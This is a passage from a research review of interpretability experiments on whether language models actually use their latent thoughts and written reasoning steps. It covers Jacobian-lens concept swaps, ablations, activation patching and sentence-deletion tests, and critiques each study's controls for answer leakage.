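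For ProsQA, the evidence is fairly strong that Coconut doesn't use its thoughts to work out the answer, though they may hold copies of it. The model barely needs them, patching them into another puzzle has almost no effect, and the answer is readable before they begin. For arithmetic, the claim that the thoughts are placeholders is wrong for the GPT-2 version of Coconut. It needs them for most of the answers it gets right, and they can override a different question when patched into it. The larger models lie somewhere in between. To find out whether their thoughts are unused or only outweighed by the question, researchers could stop the answer position from attending to the question and then swap the thoughts again.

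## Both tests on ordinary language models

When an ordinary language model answers without writing out its reasoning, any hidden reasoning steps form in its layers as it processes the prompt. They also form during written reasoning, as the model generates that text, and researchers can change the hidden state behind a written step without changing the text.

### A direction for every word

To intervene on a silent step such as "France" in the Eiffel Tower question, researchers need to know which part of an activation carries it. The logit lens is a poor guide in earlier layers, where activations have a different format from those in the final layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic corrected for this difference with what they call the Jacobian lens (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

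A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. Here it relates the residual stream at layer ℓ to the residual stream at the end of the network:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

The average covers 1,000 text samples, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation, the lens applies this matrix and then the model's usual output steps:

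lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's normalisation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, this is the logit lens.

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction that corresponds to one token. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to output "spider" at that point or later. Gurnee and colleagues average over many texts because a direction computed from a single prompt would mix the concept with how that prompt uses it.

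Usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be made by adding a few of these directions together. The part of the model's activations that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of their variance at any layer.

### Swapping one concept for another

One of the researchers' prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and in its middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model answered 6.

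For a source direction v_s and a target direction v_t, the swap works like this:

V = [v_s v_t], c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, computes how much of each direction the activation contains, and σ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays the same. The researchers made this swap at every token position, across a range of layers.

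The researchers swapped the bridge value for a random alternative of the same kind on 50 two-step factual prompts, and counted a success only if the matching answer became the model's first choice. The success rate was 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for the two larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

This is mainly evidence of sufficiency. The new value changes the answer even though the prompt still describes an animal that spins webs. But the swap also removes the old value wherever it lies along the spider direction, so less of the original information opposes the new value than when a single thought is patched in Coconut or CODI. Adding "ant" without removing "spider" would show how much the removal contributes.

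### Could the swapped direction contain the answer?

The swap doesn't use a donor run, so it can't copy a finished answer from one. The "ant" direction might still overlap with the direction for "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. If swapping the bridge value worked only through such an overlap, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The bridge swap took effect about 17 percent earlier.

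I find their arithmetic example more convincing. Sonnet 4.5 completes "(4+17)*2+7=" with 49, and the lens shows both intermediate values, 21 and 42. The researchers put 63 in place of each in turn:

| Value replaced with 63 | Remaining calculation | Model's first choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |

The same direction led to two different answers, each following from the rest of the calculation. An overlap between "63" and one answer can't explain both. In the same problem, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

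A broader test used 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, including questions about a country's capital, language and continent. The same France-to-China swap should change each of these country answers to the one for China. Across all 192 trials, 76 swaps succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words. They succeeded more often when the original concept was already strongly present along its direction. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that this lens doesn't capture. The failure with number words is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use an intermediate number, especially since numbers could be swapped in the arithmetic problem.

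### The part of the state outside the J-space

An intermediate concept also leaves traces outside the J-space, and swapping those traces might also change the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each average into a J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. They swapped each part separately on 90 two-step prompts.

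| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to the target |
|---|---|
| The concepts' own token directions | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged state | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its clean value | 6% |

The small J-space part had a much larger effect than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the last row that even the rest works through the J-space, where later layers rebuild the concept.

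That conclusion needs some caution because holding the J-space at its clean value keeps the original concept in place, so the remainder has to compete with it. The fall from 28% to 6% shows that the remainder rarely overrides the original concept, but not that it would fail in a neutral context. Removing the concept from the J-space and keeping it out would be a fairer test.

### Suppressing the J-space

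For the necessity test, the researchers found the ten most active directions at each position and removed the activation's component along each. They did not remove the direction for any token among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that the test would not simply delete the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

Heavy ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's score on the same 50 two-step prompts from close to 100% to nearly zero. The same ablation had little effect on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a passage. Scores on translation, analogies, summaries and decoding a simple cipher fell well below those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Ablation lowered GSM8K scores much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, as one would expect if writing a value down reduces the need to hold it internally.

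This is good evidence that two-step recall needs something in the J-space. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because performance on many other tasks held up and most next-word predictions on ordinary text changed little. The ablation also covers many positions and layers at once, which handles spare copies of a value better than removing them one at a time. However, it removes up to ten directions per position, so it shows only that the model needs some of the J-space's contents, whereas the swaps show that a single concept can redirect an answer.

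Gurnee and colleagues also ablated single concepts. They gave Sonnet 4.5 prompts that implied a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier middle layers had almost no effect on naming France, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing another country's direction had a much smaller effect. The early copy was therefore necessary for avoiding France but not for naming it, even though the concept was the same and the prompts were nearly identical. When naming the country, the model may rebuild "France" in later layers, where removing the direction did reduce correct answers.

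The lens can also show a concept that has no influence on the task. Across eight passages, it showed the passage's language about equally often on every task. Replacing the concept "Spanish" with "French" made the model report that a passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A researcher who tested only continuation would have concluded that the model never uses the concept.

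### Limits of the lens and outside comment

The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss longer names. When a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer depended on the unstated step "Tchaikovsky", swapping the first token of the name did not change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then built directions for whole words by averaging activations from passages that lead up to each word. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with these directions changed the answer from Russian to German. The first swap failed because of a limitation in the tool, so not every failed swap is evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

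Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache accept the swaps as causal evidence. Their main reservations concern the comparison with human consciousness, but they also suggest that the count of 25 active concepts is too high, because several tokens may describe the same object or scene. If so, replacing "spider" in a swap experiment could leave related directions in place that still push the model toward the old answer. A commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

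### Moving features into a direct answer

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, tested the states that accompany written reasoning in Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, two small older models. They gave the models GSM8K problems, either alone or after three worked solutions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then moved features from runs with the worked solutions into runs without them and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

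Moving 20 features usually raised this log-probability in the 2.8B model but had erratic effects in the 70M model. In one setting, moving two features raised it by more than 3.2 in the larger model. If the logarithms are natural, that makes the correct answer about 25 times as likely, but the answer could still be very unlikely if its original probability was tiny.

The result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because the features came from layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning about the problem. They may have carried an effect of the worked solutions, such as a higher probability that a number comes next. That would make the correct answer more likely, but also many wrong ones. Measuring the log-probability of a wrong number would help to distinguish this effect from reasoning.

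Features chosen at random often worked better than those that differed most between the prompts. Chen, Plaat and van Stein take this as a sign that useful information is spread over many features, but a general change of format could also explain it. The improvement "from 1.2 to 4.3" in their abstract seems to come from comparing selected features with random ones, rather than from comparing the model before and after patching.

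The receiving run contains the whole problem, so it supports the correct answer. The donor is a run on the same problem, and no control rules out answer leakage. For these reasons, this is the weakest of these sufficiency tests.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran a necessity test instead. They used one dictionary for both runs, whereas Chen, Plaat and van Stein trained a separate one for each prompt format, which makes it harder to say that a feature is the same in both. Wang and colleagues found the features active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after writing its reasoning. They removed these shared features from the direct run and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

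Δp = P(answer | original state) − P(answer | state without the shared features)

Across five models and four datasets, removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other features, which had almost no effect. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the written reasoning reflects concepts the direct answer depends on.

However, they took both states from the answer position and kept only problems on which the two runs gave the same answer. The shared features may represent only that answer. Removing them would then lower the answer's probability even if the two runs had reached it in completely different ways. Removing random features would not reveal this problem. The effect was generally strongest in the middle to late layers, where a finished answer is more likely to be present.

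### Requiring a predicted answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used a stricter measure of success. Their prompts list facts about invented words in the form "The r of X is Y" and ask the model to follow a chain of two to six of them, writing down each result. For each step, they made a version of the prompt with one fact changed so that the step led to a different word. They patched the state at that written word into the clean run, let the model continue, and counted a success only if it reached the answer the new word implied.

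In Qwen3-4B, patches at layer 8 produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of 851 trials, compared with 11.3% when the researchers wrote the same state to a random position. As expected, patches made after the model had given its answer never changed it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached 54.8% overall, and its rate fell from 68.4% on two-step chains to 29.7% on six-step chains.

In the receiving run, the prompt still contains the original fact and the written step still shows the original word, so the context works strongly against the patch. A 77% success rate under these conditions is good evidence that the state behind a written step can determine what follows.

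Answer leakage is harder to exclude. The donor run follows the same later links as the receiver, so the donor's own answer is also the predicted one. The last step of each chain also contains the answer, so patching that step only copies an answer. The 250 problems have 1,000 steps, of which 750 are not last steps, so the 851 trials must include some last steps. Qwen3-4B had 224 usable runs, so at most 224 trials patched a last step. Even if all of those succeeded, the rate for the remaining steps would be about 69%, which still supports the main finding. A donor whose chain continues through different links would test whether the earlier steps carry only their own word.

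Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also changed the written word itself, which is the usual way to test whether a model follows its stated reasoning. The edit produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of trials. When they compared the two methods on the same steps, only the text edit succeeded in 111 cases and only the patch succeeded in 14. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its written steps.

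I don't think the gap shows this. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the layers below, where later positions can still attend to it, so the patch may fail to change the answer even when the model depends entirely on the written step. In the paper's control, patching the underlying fact in the prompt, before the model wrote anything, changed the answer in only 83% of cases, although the model had no other source for these invented facts. The method seems to miss some real dependence, so the patch may understate reliance on the written steps, rather than the text edit overstating it.

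### When the result depends on the layer

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) found almost the opposite difference between text edits and patches. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. The model adds the second number one part at a time, for example 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed a digit in one of these numbers, such as turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the next result changed to match, in this case to 641.

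Averaged over five kinds of step, it did so 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and gave the original sum otherwise. When the researchers let the model continue freely, it usually pointed out and corrected the error. Of 60 continuations they labelled by hand, 73.3% contained an explicit correction and only 3.3% carried the error through to the final answer. In another 13.3%, the model kept the wrong working but gave the right answer.

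Kang and colleagues then studied the second addition more closely by patching the altered number's state at one layer at a time instead of editing the text. Patches at layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original. Late patches probably fail because information about the number has already reached later positions through lower layers. Early patches fail, the researchers suggest, because the model detects the mismatch and then uses information from elsewhere.

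To test this, they stopped the model from changing its attention. They recorded attention weights on 20 other sums and imposed them on the runs with the altered text:

| Attention weights during the edited run | Next result matches the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Copied from ordinary runs | 73.3% |

Freezing attention made the model follow the altered number only when the frozen weights came from ordinary runs. Weights from other edited runs did not have this effect. This fits the explanation that the model normally reads the number from the written step but shifts its attention when the number looks wrong, which is a form of self-repair. The results with frozen and responsive attention differ by about 52 percentage points.

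A researcher who only edited the text would conclude that the model seldom uses this step. The result with ordinary attention is probably closer to what happens in a clean run, because it keeps the clean run's pattern of reading. It doesn't show that the step is necessary, though, because in the free runs the model can usually reach the right result even when the step is wrong.

Text edits had very different effects in the two studies. They changed the final answer as predicted in 88% of the lookup trials but rarely in the sums. The difference in tasks may explain much of this. GPT-OSS can probably add two three-digit numbers without written steps, so it can reach the answer another way and detect the error. A chain of invented facts is harder to follow without written steps. The studies also used different models, and nobody has run both tasks on the same one. Kang and colleagues expect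 such effects on harder problems too, because each step may still be easy.

### Which written steps are enough together

A reasoning chain can run to hundreds of sentences, too many to test every combination. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, searched for small sets of sentences that are sufficient together. They studied five reasoning models on competition mathematics. They deleted sentences from the text, whereas the other researchers intervened on hidden states.

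They measured the sufficiency of a set T by giving the model the problem and only those sentences, asking for the answer, and repeating this five times:

sufficiency(T) = correct answers / 5

A set had to score at least 0.8 and be text the model was reasonably likely to write. The second requirement excludes a set that just gives the answer to a hard problem.

The researchers kept only problems that the model got wrong at least four times out of five without reasoning, so the question alone was close to a neutral context. They removed from the chains every sentence that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it, which directly controls for answer leakage. They also cut each chain off at the first point where the remaining text was enough to produce the answer, partly to avoid redundant solutions in the same chain. Then they ran a greedy search, deleting one sentence at a time.

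The table shows how much of the shortened chain remained after removal in different orders, as a range of averages across the five models:

| Order of removal | HARP problems | MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Least influential first, measured by gradients inside the model | 23–28% | 18–31% |
| Random | 24–32% | 22–33% |
| Least important first, as judged by another language model | 32–41% | 31–43% |

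In most cases, more than two-thirds of the sentences could go together, although some of them may duplicate sentences that the search kept.

The differences between the rows suggest that this happens. If restoring a sentence never did harm and each chain had only one minimal sufficient set, every order of removal would end with that set, and the sizes would be the same. Some of the variation may come from using only five samples per test, or from the requirement that the text be likely, since deleting another sentence can make an unlikely text likely again. Even so, many of these problems probably have several different sufficient sets of sentences.

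Nikankin and colleagues also trained probes that could tell important sentences from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, before the model wrote what came next. As with any probe, their accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### How neutral the receiving contexts are

The sufficiency results come from very different receiving runs, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

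| Study | What the receiving run supplies | Control for answer leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Clues to the original concept | Good in the arithmetic example, indirect for the two-step prompts |
| Chen, Plaat and van Stein | The whole problem, which supports the correct answer | None |
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | The original fact and the original written word | Partial: the donor gives the same answer as the target |
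| Kang and colleagues | The original sum and the earlier working | Partial: the predicted number is the next result, not the final answer |
| Nikankin and colleagues | A problem the model can rarely solve directly | Removes sentences that state the answer or suffice alone |

Only the text-based study uses a nearly neutral context. Three of the others use opposing contexts, which already contain a different value. Swaps failed in 30% of two-step prompts and patches failed in 23% of lookups, but those failed interventions may have supplied the right value without changing the output because the value already there overrode it.

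The lookup task could easily provide the missing combination of a neutral receiver and a full leakage control. Researchers could delete the fact behind one step from the receiving prompt and replace that step's written result with an uninformative word. They could also change the next link so that the predicted answer differs from the donor's. If the patched state still led to the predicted answer, the model would have to be combining the donor's word with a fact that only the receiver's question requires.
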